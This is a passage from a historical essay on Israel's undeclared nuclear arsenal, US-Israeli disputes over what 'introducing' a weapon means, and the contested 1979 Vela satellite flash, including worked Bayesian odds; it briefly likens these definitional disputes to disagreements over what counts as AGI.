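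The team that went in July 1969 reported that the Israelis had restricted the visit too much for a full examination, and the American ambassador asked for another visit without success. The team also blamed its own government, which it believed was "not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort" with direct questions. The Israelis, too, distinguished visits from inspections. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador in Washington and later its prime minister, told American negotiators in 1968 that a visitor was "a guest in our country—not an inspector".

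The visits still reassured American officials. In January 1968 the State Department, citing these "irregular visits", told President Johnson that it was "reasonably, though not entirely, confident" that Israel had not begun a weapons programme. Rabin also cited the visits when American officials pressed him in July 1969, saying they already gave Washington a close look at Israel's nuclear work.

### Several dates for one bomb

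Israel probably already had a bomb of some kind when the State Department wrote that sentence. Cohen and Burr (2006), in *Israel crosses the threshold*, write that Israel had reached the nuclear threshold by late 1966 and decided not to test. According to an article on the history site Bunk, Israel secretly assembled its first devices on the eve of the Six-Day War of June 1967. Hymans thinks Israel has had operational weapons "probably since 1973, and perhaps as early as 1967".

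Some of these dates are compatible because they can refer to very different capabilities. One could reasonably date a few devices put together in an emergency to 1967, and an arsenal that an air force had trained with to 1973. But the dates also vary because there is so little evidence. Israel has published no account of its programme, and American officials, who had more information than most, were unsure at the time.

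There may also have been no exact moment when Israel became a nuclear state. In April 1969 Joseph Sisco, the State Department official responsible for the Middle East, suggested that Israel might be following a "last wire" approach, in which it kept all the parts of a weapon ready and put off only the final assembly and testing. If so, even people with complete access to the program could have disagreed about whether Israel had the bomb. Albert Wohlstetter would have said it did, because he counted a state as nuclear once it was hours or days from a usable weapon, while anyone who required a test would still say it does not.

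### What it means to "introduce" a weapon

Israel and the United States had this argument over the word "introduce." In 1965 Israel promised the United States that it would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. By February 1966 the promise no longer reassured Secretary of State Dean Rusk, who complained to the Israeli foreign minister, Abba Eban, that Israel seemed to want to create ambiguity in the Arab world and was creating it in Washington too, according to the record in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* (1966).

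The dispute peaked in the autumn of 1968, when Israel wanted to buy 50 F-4 Phantom jets. States had begun signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and American officials saw the sale as their last good chance to get Israel to join. Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense and the Pentagon's negotiator, proposed strict conditions for the sale in a memorandum to his superiors. Israel would have to sign and ratify the treaty, promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or strategic missiles without American knowledge or consent, and allow inspections of specified sites twice a year.

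On 8 November Rabin read out his government's refusal. Israel had come to buy 50 aircraft, he said, and would not "mortgage the sovereignty of the State of Israel" to get them. Warnke offered to replace "inspection" with "visit" in the American draft, but the talks remained deadlocked. Israeli representatives appealed to the White House, and within days Warnke had orders to stop pressing for the agreement.

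He could still ask what the existing promise meant. The National Security Archive's *The Battle over the NPT* describes the meeting of 12 November as an almost Talmudic discussion of two terms, "introduction" and "nuclear weapons". Rabin counted a system as a weapon only if it had been tested. As a former general, he did not think an army could rely on an untested device, so a state that had never tested could not have introduced nuclear weapons. Warnke replied that the United States had not tested the Hiroshima bomb before using it. He thought a state introduced nuclear weapons as soon as it physically had them.

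Rabin also tied the word "introduce" to publicity, though Cohen and Burr's two accounts of his definition differ slightly. In their 2006 article, they report him as saying that a weapon counted as introduced only if it had been both tested and publicly declared. Burr and Cohen (2014), who edited a later release of the documents, write that either a test or an official acknowledgement would have been enough for Rabin. On either reading, Israel could build any number of bombs without breaking its promise, as long as it neither tested nor acknowledged them.

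Only two months earlier, Yigal Allon, the deputy prime minister, had used the word in the American sense. He told Rusk in September that Israel had no nuclear weapons, and linked this to the pledge not to introduce them. Either the Israeli cabinet had not settled on a meaning, or Allon was telling Rusk what Rusk wanted to hear.

Warnke told one of the historians years later that when he heard Rabin's definition, he realised that Israel already had the bomb. Years of visits by American scientists had failed to establish this. Warnke also had other clues. A week earlier he had told Rabin that the United States had some "facts" about the Israeli programme that had come as a shock, though what they were remains classified.

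The two governments gave up on a joint text and exchanged letters instead, so that neither had to accept the other's terms. Rabin repeated the old pledge and added that Israel would not use American aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. In his reply, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, Warnke wrote that the United States would treat "physical possession and control of nuclear arms" as introducing them. Rabin worried that this might look like Israeli consent to the American definition. Warnke agreed by telephone to change his last sentence, and Israel got the Phantoms.

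Sceptics about AGI often point out that people cannot agree on what the term means. In 1968 the United States and Israel could not agree on what it meant to have a nuclear weapon in the Middle East, even though they were on friendly terms, were discussing a physical object and had a treaty to refer to. Much of the vagueness was deliberate, because Israel gained from a loose definition.

### The understanding of 1969

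Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, and his officials soon reopened the question. Warnke, who stayed on for a few weeks, warned the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, that an Israeli bomb was the most dangerous development in an already dangerous region. Laird agreed that the United States should try to stop Israel from developing one. In April Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered a secret study of the options.

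Most senior officials, especially at the Pentagon, wanted to put some pressure on Israel. David Packard, Laird's deputy, wrote in July that doing nothing "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". The obvious way to apply pressure was to hold back the Phantom jets, which the United States had sold but not yet delivered, but Nixon was "leery" of doing so. When Packard and Elliot Richardson of the State Department met Rabin on 29 July, they asked for an assurance that "non-introduction" meant "non-possession". They had no threat to back up the request, and Rabin gave no answer.

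Kissinger had meanwhile worked out a different objective. In a draft dated 19 July, *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'*, Kissinger (1969) wrote that the United States would prefer Israel not to have the bomb, but could not control what Israel did and might not want to try. At most, it might persuade the Israelis "to keep what they have secret". He reasoned that an Israeli bomb would cause international trouble only once it became public. The Washington Times (2009) reports that he had in mind a possible Soviet nuclear guarantee to the Arab states after an Israeli test or announcement.

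Kissinger also described the problems with this approach. The United States would in effect be saying that it knew what Israel had and would ignore it, which would be hard to defend for a government that claimed to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. The approach would also let Israel reveal its bomb to the world "indirectly but unmistakably" without breaking its word. Burr and Cohen do not know whether the draft reached Nixon, but it describes quite closely what happened next.

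On 26 September Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone in the Oval Office. Historians have found no record of what they agreed, so they have to infer the terms from what officials wrote and did afterwards. Nixon later said he had dictated a record, but when a staff member asked for it, Kissinger wrote on the request that he had never seen it. According to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), Meir apparently promised that Israel would not test a weapon, declare one or make its capability visible, and Nixon's White House stopped pressing. Cohen and Burr think Meir probably told Nixon, openly or by implication, that Israel already had the capability. They acknowledge that this is informed guesswork, though Nixon did later tell the television interviewer Larry King that he had known for certain that Israel had the bomb.

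In October Rabin delivered his government's overdue replies, which said that Israel would not become a nuclear power and would decide about the treaty after its November election. Richardson passed them on to Nixon in the State Department's *Israel's Nuclear Program* (1969). Kissinger was satisfied because he could now point to an assurance for the record. In February 1970 Rabin told him that Israel had no intention of signing. The visits to Dimona ended that year, but nobody told lower-level officials, who were still trying to schedule the next one in June. In July Rabin said on American television that "Israel is not a nuclear country", as the NZ Press Association reported in *Israel Repeat Promise On Nuclear Arms*.

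After that, the United States wanted to keep the secret, even though it was the government best placed to tell the world that Israel had crossed the nuclear threshold. In the Soviet case, it had wanted to know the truth and then announced it within three weeks.

### What Washington knew and what it told

American officials learned about Israel's arsenal slowly and did not always share what they knew with each other. According to the National Security Archive's account of the Phantom talks, some people in the CIA had concluded by 1966 that Israel had a full nuclear weapons capability, and the agency told Johnson this in the summer of 1968. Rusk apparently did not know, and he spent that autumn urging the Israelis to renounce a weapon that Johnson had reason to think they already had.

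The claim about 1966 needs some caution. In September 1969 the State Department, with the CIA's agreement, prepared an assessment for Nixon that said only that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb". Some of the officials consulted were unsure whether Israel had assembled a complete weapon, though they did not dispute that it soon could. The CIA may have been certain since 1966 and hidden this from the other agencies, or it may have been less certain than it later seemed. Earlier that month the CIA's director, Richard Helms, had sent Nixon an envelope marked for the president's eyes only. The archive still holds the envelope, but its contents have disappeared.

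In August 1974 the intelligence agencies finally stated in a formal estimate that they believed Israel had already produced nuclear weapons. Their evidence was all indirect: Israel had acquired large amounts of uranium (partly in secret), done ambiguous work on enrichment, and spent heavily on a missile that made little sense without a nuclear warhead. The agencies did not expect Israel to confirm this by testing a weapon.

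The CIA's estimate did not become public until 1978. When a congressman asked the State Department in 1975 what it knew, officials there debated whether to go as far as the CIA had. They preferred a much vaguer answer because a leak of the CIA's view "would have the effect of fact" and cause political damage in the Middle East and among America's allies.

Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, provided the first detailed evidence from inside the site. In October 1986 the *Sunday Times* of London published his account and photographs of the underground plant where Israel separated its plutonium. Experts who examined the material for the newspaper thought that Israel might have made enough plutonium for 100 to 200 weapons. Israeli agents had already abducted Vanunu from Rome, and an Israeli court later sentenced him to 18 years in prison. The government still did not confirm that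 it had the bomb. Ehud Olmert came closer than any other prime minister in December 2006, when he seemed to include Israel in a list of nuclear powers, but his office quickly denied that he had meant it.

Nobody outside Israel knows how many weapons it has. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes yearly counts of the world's nuclear forces, put the number at about 90 in its 2025 yearbook and stressed how uncertain this was. Other estimates have reached several hundred. SIPRI's figure is lower than the one experts gave the *Sunday Times* nearly forty years earlier, probably because it was calculated differently, since there is no sign that Israel has disarmed. Analysts estimate how much plutonium the reactor has made, which depends on how hard Israel has run it, and then guess how much of that plutonium went into warheads.

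### Opacity as a model, or an exception

Around 1990, Cohen and the political scientist Benjamin Frankel called this condition opacity. An opaque nuclear state does not test its weapons, admit to having them or openly threaten anyone with them, but other governments believe the weapons exist and act accordingly. Opacity therefore differs from plain secrecy, since an arsenal can't deter governments that don't suspect it exists. Hymans says the puzzle about Israel is that it kept the secret after building the bomb, since other states also built theirs in secret.

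Cohen and Frankel expected a second generation of nuclear states to arm as Israel had, and pointed to Pakistan and South Africa. If they were right, anyone counting nuclear states by their tests would miss more and more of them.

Hymans replies that Israel is an exception. He doubts many governments would want to copy it, because opacity makes Israel's nuclear signals to enemies unclear, stunts debate about strategy at home, and has helped sustain a secret state that weakens Israeli democracy. Other countries that analysts once classed as opaque have since tested or disarmed. Hymans thinks only Pakistan among them is likely to have fielded weapons before testing. Cohen himself has moved towards this view and now describes Israel as a "sui generis proliferator", meaning one of a kind.

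Hymans has the stronger argument on the numbers, since one lasting case in eighty years is not a trend. But his explanation for why a state would skip the test, to keep the option of surprise, fits Israel less well. American records point to a simpler motive. The United States, Israel's most important friend, had made it clear that it could tolerate a hidden bomb but might not tolerate a visible one. A test would have badly damaged Israel's relations with Washington, whether or not Israeli generals valued surprise.

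Hymans also says that American intelligence learned about Israel's weapons very soon after Israel had them, so the United States at least was not open to surprise. A few people in the CIA may have known that early, but the secretary of state did not. He spent the autumn of 1968 pressing Israel to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Egypt and Dimona

Did opacity also protect Israel from a preventive attack? Egypt was the most likely attacker. In December 1960, days after news of the reactor broke, President Gamal Abdel Nasser declared that if Israel was making a bomb, Egypt would have to attack and destroy the site. He threatened preventive war again in 1966. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020) recounts that the Americans took him seriously enough to negotiate with Israel over what assurances they could give him about Dimona.

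Nasser had threatened to attack if Israel began making a bomb, which it might do years before any test. But he would have to act on that threat only if somebody could show that the work was under way. As long as Israel denied it and American visitors found nothing conclusive, he could leave the reactor alone without appearing to back down. Opacity may well have helped Israel in this way, though that would be hard to prove.

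The danger was greatest in May 1967. Egyptian jets flew over Dimona on 17 and 26 May. Egypt also planned air strikes, reportedly with the reactor among the targets, but Nasser called them off at the end of the month. Israel was secretly assembling its first devices at about this time. On 5 June it attacked first and destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground.

If Egypt held back from attacking Dimona that May, uncertainty about the bomb was probably not the main reason. Most historians trace the crisis to other causes, above all a false Soviet report that Israel was massing troops against Syria. A few writers have argued, on thin evidence, that the war was really about Dimona. Nasser also had strong reasons not to attack first, since he risked losing diplomatic support and bringing in the United States. The overflights may even have made war more likely, by giving Israeli leaders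 who feared for the reactor one more reason not to wait.

After the war Egypt was too weak to attempt such a raid for some time. The understanding between Nixon and Meir came two years after the war, so it cannot explain why Dimona survived the 1960s. Israeli denial, American reassurance and Israeli air power protected the reactor in that decade, and the role of air power is the easiest to demonstrate.

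| Question | Israel |
|---|---|
| Was the advance foreseen? | Yes. American agencies identified a weapons project in December 1960, but at least two years after construction began. |
| Was the event detected? | There was no known test to detect. Israel assembled its first devices in secret, reportedly in 1967. |
| Was it attributed? | The question hardly arose, because the reactor stood on Israeli soil. (Israel is also a suspect in the unexplained flash of 1979.) |
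| Was the state's weapon status established? | Slowly. American officials were still hedging in September 1969 and reached a firm judgement by 1974. The size of the arsenal remains uncertain. |
| Did governments agree on it? | No. Israel and the United States defined "introduce" differently, and Washington kept its own conclusion from Congress and the public. |

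## The Vela flash of 1979

At 00:53 Greenwich time on 22 September 1979, an American satellite recorded a double flash of light over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the open air gives off light in this pattern. Two obvious suspects were Israel, which had a bomb it had never openly tested, and South Africa, which was close to having one. But no government has admitted to a test that night, and scientists still disagree about whether the flash came from a nuclear explosion.

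The satellite, Vela 6911, belonged to a series that the United States began launching in 1963 to watch for above-ground nuclear tests, which the Partial Test Ban Treaty had prohibited that year. It orbited about 110,000 kilometres up and carried two light sensors called bhangmeters, one more sensitive than the other. Air Force technicians in Florida found the double hump during a routine readout. According to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006), Vela satellites had recorded 41 earlier double flashes, and later data had confirmed that each came from a nuclear explosion.

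### Why a nuclear explosion flashes twice

Wright and De Geer (2017), in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, explain how a nuclear explosion produces a flash. Within a microsecond of detonation, the bomb's materials reach about ten million degrees. They give off X-rays, which heat the surrounding air to about a million degrees and create a fireball. As the fireball expands, its growing surface makes it brighter while its falling temperature makes it dimmer. The growth has the larger effect at first, but the cooling then overtakes it, so the light peaks and starts to fade.

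The light fades because the shock front, a shell of hot compressed air, is opaque and hides the much hotter gas inside it. As the shell expands and cools further, it becomes transparent again and lets out light from the interior. This produces the second peak, when the temperature is typically about 6,000 degrees. The second pulse lasts about a hundred times longer than the first and contains 99 per cent of the light energy. Some natural events can match the brightness of a nuclear flash and others can match its timing, but Wright and De Geer know of none that matches both.

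The timing also gives the yield, because a larger explosion takes longer to go through the same stages. On 22 September the light fell to its minimum after 5 milliseconds and reached its second peak after 53. In computer models of small explosions, doubling the yield from one kiloton to two makes both times longer by a factor of about 1.3 on average. If time grows as a power k of the yield, then 2^k = 1.3 and k is about 0.38. Turning this round, an analyst who knows that an explosion of yield W₀ reached its minimum at time t₀ can estimate the yield of another as

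W = W₀ (t/t₀)^2.6

since 1/0.38 is about 2.6. The high power makes the method sensitive to error. Misreading the time by 10 per cent changes the estimated yield by nearly 30 per cent. Analysts therefore compare the estimate from the minimum with the one from the second peak, although the second is a less exact guide for small bombs. In this case the estimates roughly agreed, and most put the yield between one and two kilotons, about a tenth of the first Soviet bomb.

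The satellite could not locate the source of the light. It had a whole hemisphere in view, and a third sensor, designed to locate explosions, did not trigger because the flash was too faint. Analysts narrowed the area by working out which parts of the hemisphere no other satellite had been monitoring. This left a region about 3,000 miles across, which included the southern tip of Africa and part of Antarctica. Two other satellites with suitable sensors had some of this region in view and recorded nothing, perhaps because of thick cloud.

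### The Ruina panel's doubts

The first scientists to look at the data leaned towards a nuclear explosion as the explanation. In *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*, Burr and Cohen (2016) published a summary of the conclusions of three of these scientists, whom the CIA had consulted. They found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, but noted that the two sensors agreed less closely than usual.

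One of the three was Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had helped design the hydrogen bomb. Garwin (2019), in *More from a Ruina-panel Member*, recalls telling the CIA that it was too soon to say. The officials replied that they had to tell the president something, so he said he would bet two to one in favour of an explosion. In October he suggested that a larger group of sceptical experts check whether natural events could have combined to look like an explosion. Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, soon appointed a panel of eight scientists, including Garwin, to do this. Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), chaired the panel.

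The panel's main argument was that the second pulse did not look like light from a distant source. Both sensors receive the same light from a distant source, so a given reading on one should always correspond to the same reading on the other. Plotted against each other, the two sets of readings should form a single narrow line. They did so for twelve earlier explosions recorded by this satellite and for the first pulse of the September flash, but not for the second pulse. An object close to the satellite could cause this mismatch, because two sensors 30 centimetres apart would receive slightly different light from it.

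Lightning, cosmic rays and similar events had triggered the Vela satellites' sensors hundreds of thousands of times. About a hundred of the recordings had never been explained, and analysts called these the "zoo". The panel thought the September flash probably belonged with them. It suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors. The first few fast particles would have made the short pulse, and a slower cloud would have made the long one.

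No one found confirmed fallout either. The Air Force flew one of its largest air-sampling operations in years, and the CIA sent people to collect leaves from trees in the region, but neither effort found any. In November scientists in New Zealand reported short-lived radioactive isotopes in rainwater, but within two weeks they traced the result to contaminated samples. In 1949 the United States had a marginal filter reading, and debris then confirmed that it came from a Soviet bomb. In 1979 it had a much larger detection system, but only one recording from a satellite more than two years past its design lifetime.

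The panel reported in May 1980 that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion". Its members later described their confidence very differently. Shortly after the report, one of them told *Science* that they had started at four to one in favour of an explosion and ended at four to one against. Richard Muller, the youngest member, remembered a much bigger change. Cohen and Burr's *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* reports that he told a conference in November 2019 that the panel had at first been unanimous for a test and had finally put the chance at zero, which it softened out of "scientific politeness". The 1980 odds are probably more reliable, since they date from the time and fit the report's wording.

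### The case for a test

Many government scientists rejected the panel's conclusion. Analysts at the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories, the Naval Research Laboratory and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) judged that the satellite had probably detected a nuclear explosion, as did an Air Force contractor. Wright and De Geer used their reports, which the government had released in part by 2006, to re-examine the mismatch between the sensors.

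Sunlight reflected from the Earth constantly reaches the sensors. The electronics normally cancel it out, but they stop once a flash triggers a recording. As the satellite turns, the background light then adds a rising or falling amount to the signal, which usually becomes noticeable only after about 100 milliseconds. The panel had cut off the lines for the twelve earlier explosions where this disturbance began, so its comparison left out the part of the signal where real explosions also made the sensors disagree. In tests of Vela 6911 after September 1979, the disturbance started much sooner, at 10 to 20 milliseconds and in one case at 2, so it could have distorted the second peak on the night of the flash.

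Wright and De Geer also discovered a memory fault that the panel's report did not mention. From July 1972 to March 1978, the satellite lost the second half of every recording. It recorded only one confirmed explosion between the repair and the September flash, and that one was too faint to trigger the less sensitive sensor. The panel was therefore comparing the 1979 signal with explosions the same satellite had recorded at least seven years earlier, when its equipment was much newer.

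This weakens the panel's best argument considerably, but it doesn't prove that background light caused the mismatch, and nobody can now determine how the background behaved that night. Laser tests indicated that the sensors were working normally, although a laser pulse is a single peak of about a millisecond and does not closely imitate a bomb. The first pulse of the Vela signal also rose more slowly than the pulse from an ordinary explosion in the air would. The laboratories explained this by supposing that several tonnes of material surrounded the device, as might happen on a barge. That is plausible for a secret test at sea, but it adds a second special assumption to the case for a nuclear explosion.

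The meteoroid explanation requires more assumptions than the nuclear one. Twenty-four of the satellite's 26 sides were solar panels, and debris could have quickly entered the sensors' view only from the six panels next to them. When a fast particle hits a brittle surface such as a solar panel, most of the debris flies off at right angles to the surface, which here would have been away from the sensors. The source also had to be more than a metre and a half away, because the two sensors recorded nearly identical first pulses. The Air Force's contractor found a single object that could have produced both readings, a slowly tumbling fragment about a millimetre across with one tiny shiny facet, but called this origin "so improbable as to stress reason". The panel had instead proposed a cloud of debris, which apparently nobody ever modelled.

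Some of the numbers in this debate are weaker evidence than they look. The DIA put the chance that a single meteoroid caused the signal at less than one in a hundred billion, but that rules out only one mechanism, not every fault or accident that could affect an ageing satellite. Wright and De Geer tried to calculate how unusual the flash would be if it were a zoo event. Of 83 zoo events, about 39 were faint enough to be comparable and 3 lasted more than 100 milliseconds. Treating the two properties as independent, they multiplied 39/83 by 3/83, got 0.017, and concluded that such an event should occur once in 5,000. This looks like a mistake, because a probability of 0.017 is about one in 59, so one or two such events would be expected among 83.

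Their argument from the shape of the signal is stronger. No zoo event had a first peak like that of a nuclear explosion, and none lasted longer than about 300 milliseconds, while the 1979 flash lasted 380. In the 1990s two American laboratories fired tiny particles at bhangmeter parts and got flashes that rose very sharply and faded slowly. These looked like unexplained signals from other satellites, which suggests that meteoroids cause some zoo events. But the laboratory flashes did not look much like the 1979 flash.

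### Underwater sound and sheep

Evidence that doesn't depend on the satellite could settle the matter, and the most promising comes from underwater microphones. The Naval Research Laboratory traced sounds from that night to shallow water between Prince Edward and Marion Islands, South African possessions in the sub-Antarctic Indian Ocean. Jack Varona, a senior DIA official, said that such signals were unique to nuclear explosions at sea. Science & Global Security's *Editor's Note* (2018) adds that a Navy listening station in Newfoundland picked up a second signal, and that the sounds resembled those from French tests in the Pacific. But a British official told the State Department that acoustic records from Rarotonga, in the Cook Islands, showed nothing.

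The laboratory sent its 300-page study to the White House in June 1980, after the Ruina panel had reported. Alan Berman, the laboratory's director of research, briefed the panel in December and thought that the members did not take his results seriously. Garwin, who had decades of experience with underwater sound, missed that session. He wrote in 2019 that he "might well recognize" the event as a nuclear explosion if he could read the study, but that he could not do so from a description. He had served on a committee which showed that other experts were wrong to believe a police recording had captured the shots that killed President Kennedy, so he knew how badly acoustic evidence can mislead. By 2020 the Navy had apparently located the study and begun to review it for release, but it was still secret. The panel's second report, finished in early 1981, was also secret, and historians had not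 found a copy. Muller says that it deals with the sound evidence.

The other evidence is iodine-131 found in the thyroid glands of sheep slaughtered near Melbourne that autumn. Fission produces iodine-131, which falls with rain onto grass and collects in the thyroids of grazing animals. Its half-life is only eight days, so any detected must be recent. Van Middlesworth, a professor at the University of Tennessee who routinely tested thyroids from around the world, found it in the sheep, which had grazed where rain fell on 26 and 27 September. *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (De Geer and Wright, 2018), a companion paper with the same main title, concludes that this would fit a fallout cloud from a small test in the southern Indian Ocean.

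Wolfgang Panofsky, a member of the panel, dismissed the thyroid results after visiting the laboratory, where he found the detector unshielded. De Geer and Wright reply that he looked at the wrong detector, and that the one used for the thyroids was shielded by four inches of lead. The measurement therefore looks sound, but iodine-131 also has medical and industrial uses, and the DIA was still investigating such sources in December 1980. An earlier batch of Australian thyroids had shown nothing abnormal.

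At the 2019 conference Muller defended the panel against both papers. He said the panel's members had learned that double-humped signals were common, and that its critics suffered from confirmation bias. De Geer replied that before 1979 Los Alamos had found only one non-nuclear signal that came close. The panel's own report supports De Geer, since it mentions only a "few" double pulses among several hundred unexplained signals. Garwin was more generous to the critics than Muller, calling the first paper good and finding much of value in both, but he said he would keep the panel's view unless new evidence changed his mind.

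Burr and Cohen believe the flash was a nuclear test, and the public evidence makes that the more likely explanation. The panel's main objection is much weaker now, and nobody has shown that its alternative explanation could account for the signal. Still, the best evidence for a test is in a study that outsiders have not been able to check.

### Working out the odds

Garwin's bet is a convenient starting point for showing how evidence of this kind should change a person's mind. Bayes' rule, in its simplest form, says

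new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if there was a nuclear explosion, divided by the probability of seeing it if there was not. The evidence favours an explosion if the ratio is above one and counts against it if the ratio is below one.

Garwin began with odds of 2 to 1 that there had been an explosion, a probability of about 67 per cent. If the mismatch between the sensors is four times as likely without an explosion as with one, the odds become 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, or 1 to 2, and the probability drops to 33 per cent. If the underwater sounds are also five times as likely with an explosion as without one, the odds become 1/2 × 5 = 5/2, or 5 to 2, and the probability rises to about 71 per cent. Both likelihood ratios, 1/4 and 5, are invented for this example. Garwin never published revised odds, and nobody can properly calculate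 the ratio for the sounds while the Navy's study is secret.

The panel member who spoke to *Science* gave real figures, but only for the panel's overall change of mind. The odds went from 4 to 1 in favour of a test to 4 to 1 against, a 16-fold drop, so the panel must have found the evidence against a test quite strong. Wright and De Geer's work bears directly on that judgement. If an old satellite would often show such a mismatch during a real explosion, the invented ratio of 1/4 should be closer to one. If the ratio were exactly one, the mismatch would not be evidence either way, and the same example would end at 10 to 1 for a test.

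The same reasoning applies to the missing fallout. Varona argued that a small explosion near the surface of a remote ocean might leave no detectable debris. John Deutch, then a senior official at the Department of Energy, recalled that the Air Force took several days to send planes to the area, which he called "chillingly bad". The search would probably have found nothing even if there had been a test, so its failure is weak evidence against one, and the ratio should be only a little below one. Deutch nevertheless came to believe there had been no test.

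Multiplying ratios is also valid only if each piece of evidence is independent of the others and analysts did not go looking for matches. In this case, they searched every record they could find. A radio telescope in Puerto Rico had detected a ripple in the upper atmosphere at about the right time, and the DIA put the chance of a coincidence at no more than one in 50. But if analysts search 20 unrelated records, the chance that at least one contains a one-in-50 coincidence is 1 − 0.98^20, or about a third. Garwin complained that a DIA representative's reasoning would have counted any random data as support for an explosion. The Naval Research Laboratory, which believed there had been an explosion, did not think the ripple was related to it.

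### Israel, South Africa, both or neither

Even if the flash was a bomb, it didn't show whose bomb it was. In 1949 the Americans could attribute an explosion "somewhere over Asia" because only one country there could have caused it, but an explosion in the southern ocean could have come from any state with a device and a ship. Carter wrote in his diary on the day of the flash that it was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing".

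American officials first suspected South Africa, the nearest candidate, where satellites had found what looked like a test site in 1977. The US Director of Central Intelligence's *The 22 September 1979 Event* (1979), written that December, assumed at the White House's request that there had been a test and considered who might have carried it out. It covered India, Pakistan and even the Soviet Union, but dealt mostly with South Africa, Israel or the two together, and its conclusions pointed towards South Africa. John Despres, who was the CIA's intelligence officer for proliferation, later said the agency had overrated this possibility, because South Africa did not yet have enough enriched uranium for the device it had designed. The South African historian Anna-Mart van Wyk thinks it did have the material for a test, but agrees that it had no complete device. Since South Africa apparently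 lacked a complete device, it probably had a partner if it took part.

Suspicion has since moved to Israel, mostly because of what people have said. In February 1980 Dan Raviv of CBS News reported that Israel had carried out a test with South African help, and he lost his Israeli press credentials for evading the censor. His sources were a politician and two Israeli writers whose book had been banned. Anselm Yaron, an Israeli missile engineer visiting MIT, hinted at the same thing to Ruina, who passed it on to Washington, where officials dismissed it as speculative. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA at the time, said in the 1990s that he had always believed there was a test, most likely by Israel. On 27 February 1980 Carter wrote of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had exploded a device in the ocean near South Africa.

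None of this is proof. The American embassy in Tel Aviv thought a test would have been "the height of folly" for Israel. For years there were rumours of an intercepted message that would settle the question, but Deutch and the former head of the National Security Agency both deny that it exists. In October 1979 Gerard Smith, Carter's ambassador for non-proliferation, told Congress there was no evidence against South Africa and "an equal amount of evidence that Israel was responsible, i.e., none". Governments on both sides of the question have not disclosed what they know. According to Space.com's *The Vela Incident*, the declassified documents still have a fair amount of text blacked out that may concern cooperation between Israel and South Africa.

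Doubts about attribution compound doubts about detection. Someone who is 71 per cent sure that there was a test, and 70 per cent sure that Israel was responsible if there was one, should be only about 50 per cent sure that Israel tested a bomb. (The 70 per cent figure is invented too.) A president would need to be much surer than that before punishing a friendly country.

### The price of an answer

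Carter had strong reasons not to want certainty about the flash. Six months earlier he had brokered a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, his greatest achievement in foreign policy. A finding that Israel had tested a bomb would have forced the United States to admit that Israel had one, which Washington had avoided doing for a decade. American non-proliferation law would then have called for sanctions. Burr and Cohen think that imposing them would have been a political catastrophe, and that the admission might have wrecked the treaty.

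A South African test would have been easier to condemn, but it would still have caused diplomatic problems. African governments would have demanded broad sanctions. Britain was holding delicate talks in London about the future of Rhodesia, the United States was negotiating over Namibia, and American officials were trying to persuade South Africa to accept inspections and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American officials also worried that an unsolved explosion would make the public doubt whether anyone could enforce the complete test ban Carter wanted.

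Doing nothing also carried risks. Smith warned that it would make it harder to restrain countries such as Pakistan and India, and other officials feared accusations of a cover-up. The administration told its closest allies about the flash within days, but kept it from the public until the news leaked on 25 October. In *My Involvement with the 1979 Vela Satellite (6911) Event*, Weiss (2019) recalls that he first heard of the flash from an ABC News report, although he worked for the Senate on nuclear proliferation. He says a senior State Department official later warned him that he would destroy his reputation if he kept calling the flash a nuclear test.

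The panel's finding removed most of these difficulties. In January 1980 it initially concluded only that it could not determine what had caused the flash. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance promptly told his diplomats to reopen nuclear talks with South Africa. That month White House officials agreed that "we don't know what happened" and that policy should proceed on that basis. Yet according to a White House memorandum from those weeks, the CIA put the probability of a nuclear test at over 90 per cent.

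Accounts differ on whether White House pressure shaped the panel's findings. Varona called the report a "whitewash, due to political considerations". Alden Mullins, who had analysed the South African programme for the Livermore weapons laboratory, remembered Ruina telling him in 1985 that his job had been to see whether there was any explanation other than a nuclear explosion. Muller said that this did not reflect the views of the rest of the panel and found the idea of political pressure laughable. Garwin wrote that he and the members he knew well would have resigned rather than slant their findings.

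There is no good evidence that anyone told the scientists what to conclude, and the White House didn't need to. It had asked them a narrow technical question, whether something other than a bomb could have caused the signal, and had left out the intelligence about who might have tested one. Despres made much the same point in 2019. Acting against Israel or South Africa would have required far stronger proof than the agencies had, so an inconclusive report was convenient. Carter could privately come to believe that Israel had tested a bomb while the official position remained that the cause was unknown.

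| Question | The Vela flash |
|---|---|
| Was the advance foreseen? | Only in general. Washington had watched South Africa for signs of a test since 1977 and had credited Israel with weapons since 1974. |
| Was the event detected? | A satellite recorded a flash, and officials knew within hours. Scientists still dispute whether it was nuclear, though a small test is the likelier explanation. |
| Was it attributed? | No. Israel, perhaps with South African help, is the leading suspect, mainly on circumstantial evidence and hearsay. |
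| Was the state's weapon status established? | No. Even a confirmed explosion would have revealed nothing about a particular state's weapons until someone showed whose it was. |
| Did governments agree on it? | No. American agencies contradicted the White House panel, South Africa denied any knowledge of a test, and Israel has never acknowledged one. |

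## India's tests of 1974 and 1998

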